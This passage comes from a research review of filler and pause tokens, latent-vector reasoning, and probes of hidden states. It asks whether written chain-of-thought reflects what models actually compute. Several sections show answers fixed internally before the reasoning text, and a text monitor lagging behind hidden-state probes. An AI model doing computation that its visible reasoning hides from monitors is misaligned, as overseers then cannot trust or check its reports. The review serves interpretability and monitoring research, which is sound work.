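In one test, Opus 4.5 reasoned in words in 61.1% of replies, and 67.4% of the remaining replies were correct. When the experimenters wrote the start of the answer for it, it reasoned in words in only 0.3% of replies, and its accuracy was 57.0%. Discarding the replies with reasoning would have nearly doubled the apparent gain over direct answers, from 11 points to 22. The same caveat applies to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, though neither showed a gain of more than three points.

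### Why the newer tests found more

Newer models only partly explain the difference, because the tests changed too. Lanham and colleagues used exam-style questions without demonstrations, while the largest recent gains come from short calculations with five or ten demonstrations of filler. When Jang and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on MMLU and ARC without demonstrations, their scores barely changed with filler, much like those of the 2023 model. Exam questions often depend on whether the model knows a fact, and extra positions can't supply a fact it never learned. For the one-fact task, by contrast, Brauer and colleagues first removed every fact the model couldn't reliably recall on its own, so the remaining difficulty was combining the fact with the sum.

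### Does filler help through computation?

If filler helped only by adding positions, any filler of the same length should work equally well. Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 kinds, including Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, animal names and the word "pause" repeated. Almost all of them helped Opus 4.5, and none hurt it. On four-digit multiplication, however, random numbers and digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy when the prompt had no demonstrations and raised it when there were ten. In general, the kinds that hurt Qwen most without demonstrations helped it most with five or ten.

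At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler lowered Qwen3-235B's score when there were no demonstrations, and the average loss across all 17 was 1.8 points. With ten demonstrations, every kind helped, by 2.1 points on average. More demonstrations didn't always increase the gain, which averaged only 0.1 points with 100 filler tokens and twenty demonstrations. These effects are small, but the reversal shows that adding positions isn't enough to improve the score, because a given filler adds the same number of positions with or without demonstrations. The demonstrations may help the model treat the filler as a lead-in to a short answer instead of as text to continue. They may also affect what the model computes over the filler, so the reversal doesn't rule out a benefit from computation.

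Filler can also change the form of the reply. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers with 90.6% accuracy when given ten demonstrations and no filler. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while using animal names reduced it to zero. The model could still multiply, but it had switched from short answers to very long replies, and it did the same when animal names made up only a quarter of the filler. Some filler could also raise accuracy by making a model more likely to answer in the expected form, so an accuracy score alone can't distinguish better arithmetic from better formatting.

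Placing filler before the question seems to give a cleaner test of whether it helps through added computation. The model's computation at those filler tokens can't use the question, because the question comes later. If filler merely prompted the model to be careful, it might do so in either position. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed before the question. Baherwani and colleagues found much the same with Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. On multiplication, the model scored 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with filler after the question and 73.4% with filler before it. On nested arithmetic, it scored 45.8%, 52.5% and 44.2%, respectively.

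Moving the filler cuts it off from the question, but also closes the gap between the question and the answer. This result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model works on the question in the filler columns.

Baherwani and colleagues separated these changes in Qwen3-235B by keeping the filler after the question but blocking its attention to the question and everything else before the filler. The answer position could still attend to everything. On multiplication without demonstrations, the model scored 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with counting numbers as filler, and 60.7% with the same filler blocked. Blocking also made little difference to the log-probability of the correct answer, which rose by 0.63 with normal attention and 0.64 with the block. In another run with a lower baseline, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 47.2% with normal filler and 48.8% with blocked filler.

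In the blocked condition, the filler positions could not have computed any part of the multiplication because they had no access to the numbers. The gain must have come from something else, such as the shift in position or attention. The filler positions may still have interacted with one another. When Baherwani and colleagues instead blocked attention among them, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 48.1% but stayed well above the 42.0% for direct answers.

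This result comes from one model on one task, and the gains from filler were only about four to nine points. Other models may gain for a different reason. In DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues could decode intermediate values from the activations at the dot positions, which suggests that the model uses those positions to work on the question. A gain from filler therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has done useful computation at the filler positions. The experimenter also needs to check whether the gain depends on the filler having access to the question.

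### Filler compared with written reasoning

Written reasoning did far better than filler in the early tests on GSM8K and AQuA, and the gap remains in newer models, at least on synthetic problems. Baherwani and colleagues describe the gains from filler as small next to those from written reasoning on the same tasks. They chose four-digit multiplication partly because frontier models couldn't do five-digit multiplication without writing out their working. Even with filler, Opus 4.5 got 43% of the nested arithmetic problems wrong.

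Filler may also help alongside written reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. In their maths tests, Jang and colleagues gave models worked solutions from the benchmarks and then added filler before the answer. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, Gemma 3 4B did best with 256 filler tokens. Llama 3.1 8B did worse on MATH-500 with shorter filler but improved markedly at 256 tokens. On GSM8K, it improved at first and then declined as the filler grew longer. Qwen2.5 14B gained little or nothing on either benchmark.

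## Training models to use pause and filler tokens

Most of the models tested with dots and counting numbers had not been trained to use them. Including the extra tokens in training gives a fairer test of whether a transformer can learn to compute over positions that carry no information.

### Pause tokens, step by step

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, added a pause token to the vocabulary of models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters. They pretrained the models to predict the next token across 200 billion tokens of web text, then finetuned them on one particular task.

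During pretraining, the experimenters inserted pauses at random positions, about one for every ten tokens. If P stands for a pause, a sentence might become "The cat P P sat on the mat." Training normally penalises a model at every position for predicting the next token badly, but the experimenters skipped the penalty wherever the next token was a pause. In this example, they skipped it at "cat" and at the first P, and applied it as usual at the second P, where the next token is "sat". The model therefore never had to predict when a pause would come, and it had two extra columns to work with before predicting "sat".

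In finetuning, the experimenters added 10 or 50 pause tokens after each question and computed the loss only on the answer. At test time, they added the same number of pause tokens and read the first token of the answer from the model's output at the last one. Like filler dots, pause tokens add no serial steps.

The table shows the larger model's scores with whichever number of pauses did better. Scoring differs between tasks, but higher is always better.

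| Task | No pauses | Pauses in finetuning only | Pauses in pretraining only | Pauses in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (recall a fact) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (recall a fact) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
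| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choose the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Using pauses in both stages raised the score on eight of the nine tasks. The gain was 19.5 points on SQuAD and 7.9 on CommonSenseQA, but no more than 3.3 on any other task. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about as large as the variation between finetuning runs.

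Adding pauses only during finetuning helped much less, and scores on GSM8K and Web Questions fell. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, which a short round of finetuning can't undo. Without pauses at answer time, the pause-pretrained model scored only 38.4 on SQuAD (fourth column), which mostly rules out the possibility that pretraining with pauses simply produced a better model.

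The SQuAD gain should be treated with some caution because it disappeared in the 130-million-parameter model, although that model gained on six tasks overall. Goyal and colleagues also repeated only the finetuning, so the variation they report doesn't include differences between pretraining runs. And a model trained with pauses in both pretraining and finetuning did far worse when it got none at test time.

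Goyal and colleagues also tried putting the pauses before the question, which gave a SQuAD score of 44.0. This is a weaker check than the similar test on Claude Opus 4.5, where filler before the question could not use information from the question. In their setup, attention runs in both directions across the question and pauses, so even a pause at the front can use that information.

### A task where dots can replace the working

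The pause experiments don't show what the model computes over the extra positions. Pfau and colleagues could work out in advance what dots might usefully do in 3SUM, the search for three items that add up to zero when only last digits count. Take these four items:

- A = (0, 5)
- B = (7, 5)
- C = (2, 2)
- D = (1, 3)

The sums of the six pairs are A+B = (7, 0), A+C = (2, 7), A+D = (1, 8), B+C = (9, 7), B+D = (8, 8) and C+D = (3, 5). Adding B to C+D gives (10, 10), which counts as (0, 0), so the answer is "True".

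A model can write out these pair sums before answering. It can also compute them over dots, because no sum depends on another. At each dot, the model attends to two items and adds them in one layer, then searches in the next layer for a third item that cancels the sum. At the answer position, it checks whether the search succeeded at any dot.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer Llama-style model with 34 million parameters from scratch. Half of its 10 million training examples contained written pair sums, and the other half had dots in their place. With lists of six items, a model could learn the task with or without dots. With twelve items of three digits each, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% for a model that answered directly, which is close to guessing on this data. The direct-answer model had trained for five times as many steps, so too little training probably doesn't explain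 its lower accuracy.

The second task, 2SUM-Transform, is to count the pairs that add to zero. The experimenters shift the items' digits in one of ten ways before the model sees them, and only the last token of the question identifies the shift used. The model can't do much until it reaches that token. The best of five runs scored 95.1% with written reasoning, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would score 63%.

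This filler, however, repeated the shifted items with a dot after each one. The repetition adds no new facts, but it places a copy of every item after the token that specifies the shift, so the model can undo the shift at each copy's position. 3SUM is therefore cleaner evidence that blank positions can help.

### Why the model needed the right written examples

When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, with 14 items per list, all three runs stalled at about 71% accuracy, no better than answering directly. The only training signal was whether the final "True" or "False" was correct, so nothing showed the model that it should add A and B at one position and C and D at another. Training on written pair sums gives the model a correct value at each position, and it can reuse the same computation when dots replace the sums.

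Written reasoning of a different form didn't transfer to dots. In another set of runs, the examples checked the digits in order and continued only with triples that passed. For the four items above, the first digits of A, B and C add up to 9, those of A, B and D to 8, and those of A, C and D to 3, so all three triples fail. Only B, C and D pass, with a sum of 10, so only their second digits are added. This saves work, but whether the second sum is needed depends on the result of the first, and a dot can't record that result for a later pass to use.

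In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of this serial reasoning and dots did no better with dots than models that answered directly. The ninth scored above 95%, but it still reached 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it barely used them. Most reasoning that people write out is serial in this way, so Pfau and colleagues doubted in 2024 that ordinary text would teach large models to use filler. Researchers have since measured gains from filler in models that weren't specifically trained to use it, which suggests that some models learn to use it anyway, at least where the gains come from computation.

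### Checking what the dots had computed

Pfau and colleagues tested whether a trained model's hidden states at the dots held anything useful. They froze all of the model except its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available, reaching 98% with about 60% of the original 184. Since the earlier layers couldn't change, the improvement had to come from what those layers already computed at the dots.

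The retrained layer might have solved part of the problem itself, using the dots only as extra space for its own computation. Pfau and colleagues therefore repeated the test on lists of ten one-digit items, which a model can solve directly. On these lists, 2% of the dots were enough for 100% accuracy. More dots helped only on the problem that required them, which makes it more likely that the dots' columns were computing the pair sums.

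The experimenters also made 3SUM easier to learn by giving the model each item as a ready-made vector with its position marked, whereas a model reading ordinary text has to find the items first.

### Real notes compared with blanks

A model that can learn to use blank tokens may still do better with informative ones. In *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write notes while reading the input. In their chess tasks, the input is a list of moves such as "b8 c6", which gives the starting square and the destination but not the piece. The model learned to insert the piece's letter, writing "b8 N c6" for a knight. As a control, they gave another model the same blank symbol in that place every time.

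The note and the blank each take up one token in the same position, so the number of positions is the same in both cases. The table gives accuracy on games longer than any in training.

| Task | No extra tokens | Blanks | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the piece on a square | 82.9% | 84.8% | 94.8% |
| Predict where a piece moves next | 39.8% | 40.4% | 41.8% |

The blanks helped by about two points at most, which is within the variation between runs. Notes helped far more on the first task, where they save the model a chain of lookups. To name the piece on c6, a model with notes can find the last move to c6 and read the letter beside it. Without notes, it may have to trace the piece back through earlier moves to its starting square. Predicting the next move also takes strategy, which the letters don't provide.

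The comparison isn't entirely even. The model that wrote notes also saw the correct piece for every move during training, and some of its advantage may come from that extra training information. Notes also did better than blanks in another of the paper's tasks, which asks about people and objects in short stories. But in that task a single blank replaced a whole sentence, so the notes had many more positions as well as more information.

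### Attempts to train a large model

Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler, which helps it only in some settings. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. Each prompt contained ten demonstrations with various kinds of filler, and the model wrote its own filler before answering. The reward depended only on the answer, but training could still change what the model computed while writing the filler.

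On four-digit multiplication, the model settled within about 30 training steps on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet as filler. It also produced new kinds of filler, such as lists of cities. Training improved the model's multiplication, but the trained model did nearly as well without filler. Filler raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by only 1.07%, and it did little for single-attempt accuracy. On nested arithmetic, the filler the model used most kept changing until late in training, and the gain from filler was not much larger.

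Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets the model consider several candidate answers internally. They have no direct evidence for this, and they note that more varied answers would be enough to explain a gain measured over eight attempts. In every configuration they tried, supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates prepared examples, failed to produce a lasting gain from filler.

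These failures resemble the earlier ones. Qwen3-235B had not been pretrained with pauses, and a reward for the final answer gives as little guidance about each filler position as training on dots alone did in Pfau and colleagues' runs. But these results cover only one model on two synthetic tasks, so a different method might still succeed.

### Abstract tokens that vary with the question

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to write up to 128 tokens from a new vocabulary of 64 before answering. The tokens have names such as "token A" and start as random vectors, so they mean nothing at first. Unlike dots, the tokens a model writes can differ from question to question. Each can carry up to six bits to the next forward pass, because it is one of 64 (2⁶) options.

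The first stage of training is a warm-up that alternates between two steps:

1. The model sees a question, reasoning in words, abstract tokens and the correct answer, in that order. The abstract tokens can attend to the question and the words, but the answer can attend only to the question and the abstract tokens. Anything useful in the words has to reach the answer through the abstract positions.
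2. The experimenters remove the words. The model writes abstract tokens from the question alone and trains on those tokens together with the correct answer.

After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce abstract sequences that lead to answers another language model scores highly. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source. The last column includes both the reasoning and the response.

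| Training | MATH-500 | HotpotQA | Average tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 51.1 | 1,205 |
| Pauses in finetuning only | 78.6 | 49.0 | 142 |
| Written reasoning, removed step by step | 88.6 | 52.7 | 169 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 | 53.7 | 173 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 58.8 | 144 |
| Written reasoning, finetuning and reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 58.1 | 1,671 |

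The full method scored close to written reasoning on maths and slightly above it on HotpotQA, with far fewer tokens. Finetuning with pauses lowered the score on both, and Ramji and colleagues take this as support for the finding that pauses need to be in pretraining. But the untrained model averaged 1,205 tokens on MATH-500, so it was evidently writing out its working. The drop from 82.4 to 78.6 is therefore measured against long written answers, and it doesn't show whether pauses beat an equally short answer without them.

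It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the abstract tokens. The method in the third row trains the model on written reasoning and gradually deletes the steps until none are left. It uses no abstract tokens, yet it matched the warm-up on maths for this model. With two smaller models, the warm-up did about two points better. Much of the gain could therefore come from training a model to do more of the reasoning internally.

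When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the abstract tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. They interpret this as evidence that the model had learned to combine the tokens into something like a language. The order seems to carry some information, but a shuffled sequence is unlike anything the model trained on, which could lower accuracy by itself. Substituting abstract tokens from a different question would better test whether the tokens hold information about the problem.

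On harder problems, abstract tokens don't seem to replace ordinary text entirely. The model averaged 3,438 tokens on AIME 2025, a maths competition. If the limit of 128 abstract tokens applied there too, the ordinary response averaged more than 3,300 tokens, which is long enough to include substantial written working.

### Feeding hidden states back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, leave out tokens for part of the reasoning. Their method, Coconut, feeds the last layer's output vector directly into the first layer as the next input. The model does this several times and then returns to writing ordinary tokens.

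Unlike a dot, the fed-back vector changes with the result of the previous pass, so each step can build on the last. Ten such vectors lengthen the longest chain of layer operations as much as ten written tokens would, though they can look like filler because a reader sees no reasoning in them.

A fed-back vector can also carry more information than a single token. If a model searching a maze reaches a fork with three paths and writes its next step, it normally has to name one of them, whereas a vector can represent all three at once. Hao and colleagues report that Coconut learned to search several branches in this way and did better than written reasoning on some logic tasks that need a lot of search. Ramji and colleagues report that such methods still perform worse than written reasoning, so the advantage may not extend far beyond those tasks.

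*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related design called CODI, which also reasons in vectors. A student model learns to give the correct answer and, at certain steps, to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words.

### From trained filler to ordinary reasoning

Training can teach models to use meaningless tokens, so useful computation doesn't always require readable text. Ordinary reasoning text may not help in the same way, though. The successful experiments changed the training so that models could use the extra tokens, and the same tokens did little without that change.

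Ordinary text also differs from pauses in what the model is trained to predict. Goyal and colleagues skip the loss where the next token is a pause, so the computation at that position doesn't have to predict anything and can be used for the answer. When a model learns to write "Tungsten has atomic number 74", the computation at "number" has to predict 74. It may also do other useful work, but training ties it to the sentence's content.

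Several of these methods relied on readable reasoning during training. Pfau and colleagues needed to train on written pair sums, CODI trains a model to copy a teacher that reasons in words, and Ramji and colleagues' models scored no better than the untrained model on MATH-500 without the warm-up. A model can learn from the content of written steps and later solve problems without writing them, so its success doesn't show that the content never mattered.

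## What measurements inside the model show

Researchers can examine an open model's hidden states, which are the vectors that each layer passes to the next. This lets them study what the model computes over extra tokens, which accuracy scores alone can't show.

### Reading, probing and copying hidden states

A transformer ends with an output matrix, which turns the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. If "74" scores higher than any other number at the third dot after the tungsten question, the hidden state there probably represents 74. The method needs no training, but Brauer and colleagues warn that it is unreliable in early layers and misses anything the output matrix can't translate into tokens.

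A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict, for example, which of four options the model will choose. It can detect information that the logit lens misses. It can also learn to solve part of the problem itself, so researchers often train a second probe on random labels, which should do no better than chance.

Both methods show that information is present in the hidden states, but the model may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers copy states from one run of the model into another. For example, they could run the question about tungsten and carbon, but replace the states at the dots with those from a question about iron and carbon. If the answer moves from 80 towards 32, the model was using the information in those states. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have the same information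 elsewhere.

### Facts and sums above the dots

Brauer and colleagues first measured attention in DeepSeek V3. With or without filler dots, the answer position gives most of its attention to the instructions and demonstrations. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, the question gets only 3–4% at that layer, while the dots get 13% when there are 10 of them and 18% when there are 100. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots. Information from the question therefore seems to reach the answer largely through the dots, though attention weights don't show what that information is.

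When the logit lens was applied to sums of two atomic numbers with ten filler dots, the first number showed up most strongly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

Brauer and colleagues also recovered many of these values without knowing what to look for, by pooling the highest-scoring tokens across the dots and the later layers for each question. One list started with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", which points to boron (5) and neptunium (93). Among correctly answered questions, both atomic numbers were the top two number tokens in 35% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 74% for Kimi K2. When another language model interpreted the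 top 50 tokens, these figures rose to 82% and 90%. Most of that gain came from words such as element names and disappeared when the list contained only numbers.

To test whether DeepSeek V3 used these values, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. The first question might ask for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107), and the second for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128). They ran the first question but copied in the stored keys and values for 100 dots from the second. On average, this moved the second question's answer from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

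The model gave the donor's answer in only 13% of pairs, rising to 22% when the donor run had been right and the other run wrong. The dots influence the answer without fully determining it, perhaps because the model can still read the original question directly at the answer position. On systems of equations, the donor's answer rose in rank from 236th to 15th. The copied dots changed the model's answer in 35% of pairs, but the answer matched the donor's in only 6.4% of pairs. Most changes disrupted the calculation instead of replacing its result with the donor's.

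A more precise version of the test checked whether the model uses the positions where the logit lens finds a number. On sums of two facts with 50 dots, the filler region had 53 positions, and the lens often found the first number at 12 of them. Copying just those 12 produced 93% of the shift in rank that came from copying all 53. Copying the other 41 had little effect and never made the model give the donor's answer. The results were much the same for the second number.

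This is good evidence that DeepSeek V3 does useful computation at the dot tokens, even though no one trained it specifically to use them. Pfau and colleagues' earlier test with frozen layers gave similar evidence for a small model trained on dots. On short problems like these, a model evidently doesn't need informative words to compute intermediate values.

### Why the choice of filler matters in Qwen3-235B

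Baherwani and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-235B as it counted the variables in a piece of code. Animal names helped a lot on this task and Fibonacci numbers helped little, though neither has anything to do with the code. The model kept most of the gain from using animal names throughout when it had 50 tokens of animal names followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers, but it did worse with the reverse order than with Fibonacci numbers alone.

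They then copied hidden states from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed. They also trained a probe at each layer to predict the correct answer from the average hidden state across the filler, where chance accuracy is 20%. The table gives the layers for which they report both results.

| Layer (of 94) | Accuracy gap closed by copying | Probe accuracy, animal names | Probe accuracy, Fibonacci numbers |
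|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 30 | 114% | 67.3% | 54.0% |
| 60 | 40% | 65.3% | 53.3% |
| 90 | −6% | 69.3% | 44.7% |

Copying the states at any tested layer up to layer 30 closed more than 90% of the gap. The probe results are evidence against the early layers doing the useful computation. At layer 0, the probe detects nothing about the answer, yet copying closes nearly the whole gap, probably because copying at that depth does much the same thing as putting the animal names into the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues note that early states may steer later computation without containing any of its results.

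At layer 90, by contrast, the probe can predict the answer well from the animal names, but copying those states doesn't help, because the answer position has only a few layers left to use them. Information that a probe can easily read from the filler may therefore come too late to affect the answer.

These results are compatible with the ones from DeepSeek V3 because the researchers copied different things. Brauer and colleagues kept the filler the same and changed the question, so the copied states held different information about the question. Baherwani and colleagues changed only the filler, so the effect could come from animal names putting the model into a more helpful state for the task.

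Baherwani and colleagues did not find one mechanism that held across tasks and types of filler. On multiplication, some of the gain remained even when the filler couldn't attend to the question. Extra room for computation explains the DeepSeek results fairly well, but not the advantage of animal names here.

### Dots and written steps compared

Brauer and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare dots with written reasoning on systems of equations. Solving the earlier example produces the values 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129, in that order. When DeepSeek V3 answers directly, the early values appear in earlier layers at the answer position and the result appears in later ones. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same order by layer but are spread across the dots, so the model seems to be doing its usual single pass over more token positions.

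When the model writes its reasoning, each value instead appears just before the position where the model writes it. This fits the theory that each written result lets the next step start again from the bottom layer. The comparison covers one task, and Brauer and colleagues present it as a visual summary, not as proof that the model uses two different algorithms. A model also has to represent "79" before it can write "79", whether or not later steps use the written number. To find out whether they do, an experimenter has to change that number.

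### Written numbers as program variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, made this kind of change in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They finetuned it on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers. When the model answered multiplication problems directly, it began to struggle once the numbers reached three digits, but it was nearly always right when it wrote out the steps.

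To multiply 8,493 by 7, the model works through the digits from the right. It writes 3 × 7 = 21, puts down 1 and carries 2. The next step is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, and the final product is 59,451. When the experimenters changed the written carry from 2 to 4, the model wrote 59,471, which is the answer the procedure gives with a carry of 4. The model had therefore used the written number as a carry.

Changing a written number did not always change the answer. In one case, the experimenters changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7,967 by 1. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still gave the product as 7,967. It had apparently learned to copy the number when multiplying by 1, rather than use the working it had just written. Shortcuts like this were the largest source of failed interventions on multiplication.

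The words around the numbers mattered much less. Zhu and colleagues finetuned the model on reasoning stripped of words such as "carry", leaving only numbers and symbols, and multiplication accuracy hardly changed. They then replaced each intermediate result's digits with a single vector encoding the whole number. Multiplication accuracy stayed almost the same, but accuracy fell by 9% on four-by-five grids, where the vectors had to hold larger numbers.

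For these tasks, then, the benefit comes from the intermediate values, and people don't have to be able to read them. That may not hold for ordinary reasoning. The model had trained on one fixed procedure for each task, so a number's position was enough to show what it stood for. A model facing an unfamiliar problem has no such layout and may need words to keep track of what each number means.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much the model could do between one written value and the next. Normally, each new value in the grid task takes one comparison and one addition. When they merged neighbouring values, some steps needed up to three of these operations in a row. The model still handled one- and two-digit values, but its accuracy on longer ones fell to nearly zero. Probes could read the next value only from about layer 20 onward, which leaves few layers for further steps before the model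 writes the value.

### How early the answer can be read

Reasoning models often write hundreds of words on questions that need no calculation. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how soon the final answer becomes readable in two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used a cleaned-up version of the MMLU exam questions and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and compared three ways of predicting the model's final choice from part of its reasoning:

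- A probe read the hidden states of all the tokens so far.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose immediately, as in Lanham and colleagues' truncation test.
- A monitor, which was another language model, read the text and reported which option it favoured, or "N/A" if it didn't yet favour one.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, well before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in rate between the probe and the monitor was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, where zero means the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder GPQA questions, the text revealed the answer somewhat later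 than the hidden states did.

On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave more than 90% probability to DeepSeek-R1's final answer before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

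The probe had to combine information from many tokens to do this. It averaged 88% accuracy across all points in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU, compared with 32% for a probe that read one token at a time and 28% for one trained on random labels. The probe used on GPQA had been trained only on MMLU, which might have made the answers to hard questions look less readable than they were. But forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same difference between the two benchmarks.

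Forced answering is also the better evidence on whether the text was needed. If a model cut off after a few words chooses the same option it would have chosen after a thousand, the rest of the text wasn't needed for that choice, either for its meaning or for the computation it allowed. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half of the tokens.

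The term "performative" suggests pretence, which these results don't show. The monitor was instructed to answer "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option, so it would lag whenever the model reviewed the options before choosing one. A model may write out a review even when its internal state already indicates the answer, because training rewarded correct answers and did little to discourage long responses. The text can also matter even when the model starts with a fairly confident answer. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that is correct for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

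Such changes of direction seem to reflect real uncertainty. Phrases like "wait" or "let me reconsider" were about half as common in reasoning where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045 elsewhere). But Boppana and colleagues found that the phrases didn't consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction, so they couldn't tell whether writing the phrase changed the model's answer or only reflected a change that had already happened.

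How much reasoning text it takes to answer a question also depends on the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance on the same MMLU questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. On questions that are hard for a given model, the text does seem to help it reach the answer. The probe can't show whether the content or the added computation helps, because each new sentence adds both.

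### What a probe may be picking up

A probe can also predict the model's final answer without detecting a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes the name of an option, its hidden state has to contain that name. If that option is also the final answer, a probe that detects only the next word will seem to have detected a decision.

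The test used puzzles with several named candidates and examined the point just before the model first mentioned a wrong one. At that point in Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to be named 97% of the time, while another, trained to find the final answer, was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. The final-answer probe did about as poorly sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but was right 86% of the time one token before.

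This doesn't seem to explain the early answers on MMLU. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B similar exam questions and used a probe that read all the tokens so far. The final answer was much easier to decode than the option the model was about to mention, and it could be decoded even before the model had referred to any option. The model, the task and the probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so the two experiments don't show which difference reversed the result.

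In an exploratory test on the puzzles, they also copied hidden states from one point to another within a single piece of reasoning. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate, they inserted the state from just before it named another. The model named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they left the states alone. In Zhu and colleagues' multiplication, by contrast, altering a single carry could change the product. The next step uses the carry directly, whereas a model can name the wrong candidate and still reach the right answer from the rest of the text.

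## Wrong and irrelevant worked examples in the prompt

Wei and colleagues used demonstrations with correct reasoning steps. To test whether models learn how to reason from such steps, other researchers put bad reasoning in the demonstrations. They left the new question unchanged, let the model write its own reasoning, and measured how often it reached the right answer. If models do learn how to reason from demonstrations, ones with bad reasoning should remove most of the benefit.

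### One demonstration in four versions

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote eight demonstrations for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the question is how many are left after they eat 35. The table gives four versions of the reasoning, slightly shortened.

| Version | Reasoning and answer |
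|---|---|
| Valid | Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister 42, so together they had 32 + 42 = 74. After they ate 35, they had 74 − 35 = 39. The answer is 39. |
| Invalid | Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister 42, so her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more. They ate 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so they had 45 − 6 = 39. The answer is 39. |
| Out of order | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left. Leah had 74 − 35 = 39 at first and her sister 35, so together they had 42. The answer is 39. |
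| Irrelevant | Patricia wants to donate 19 inches of hair and keep 31. It is 29 inches long now but has to reach 19 + 31 = 50, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21 more. The answer is 21. |

The invalid version starts from the right numbers but compares the sisters' chocolates instead of adding them, and it reaches 39 only by using an unexplained 6. The irrelevant version has correct arithmetic but answers a different question.

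Wang and colleagues tested four models on 800 GSM8K questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each kind of demonstration. The first column is for demonstrations that gave only the answer.

| Model | Answer only | Valid | Invalid | Out of order | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
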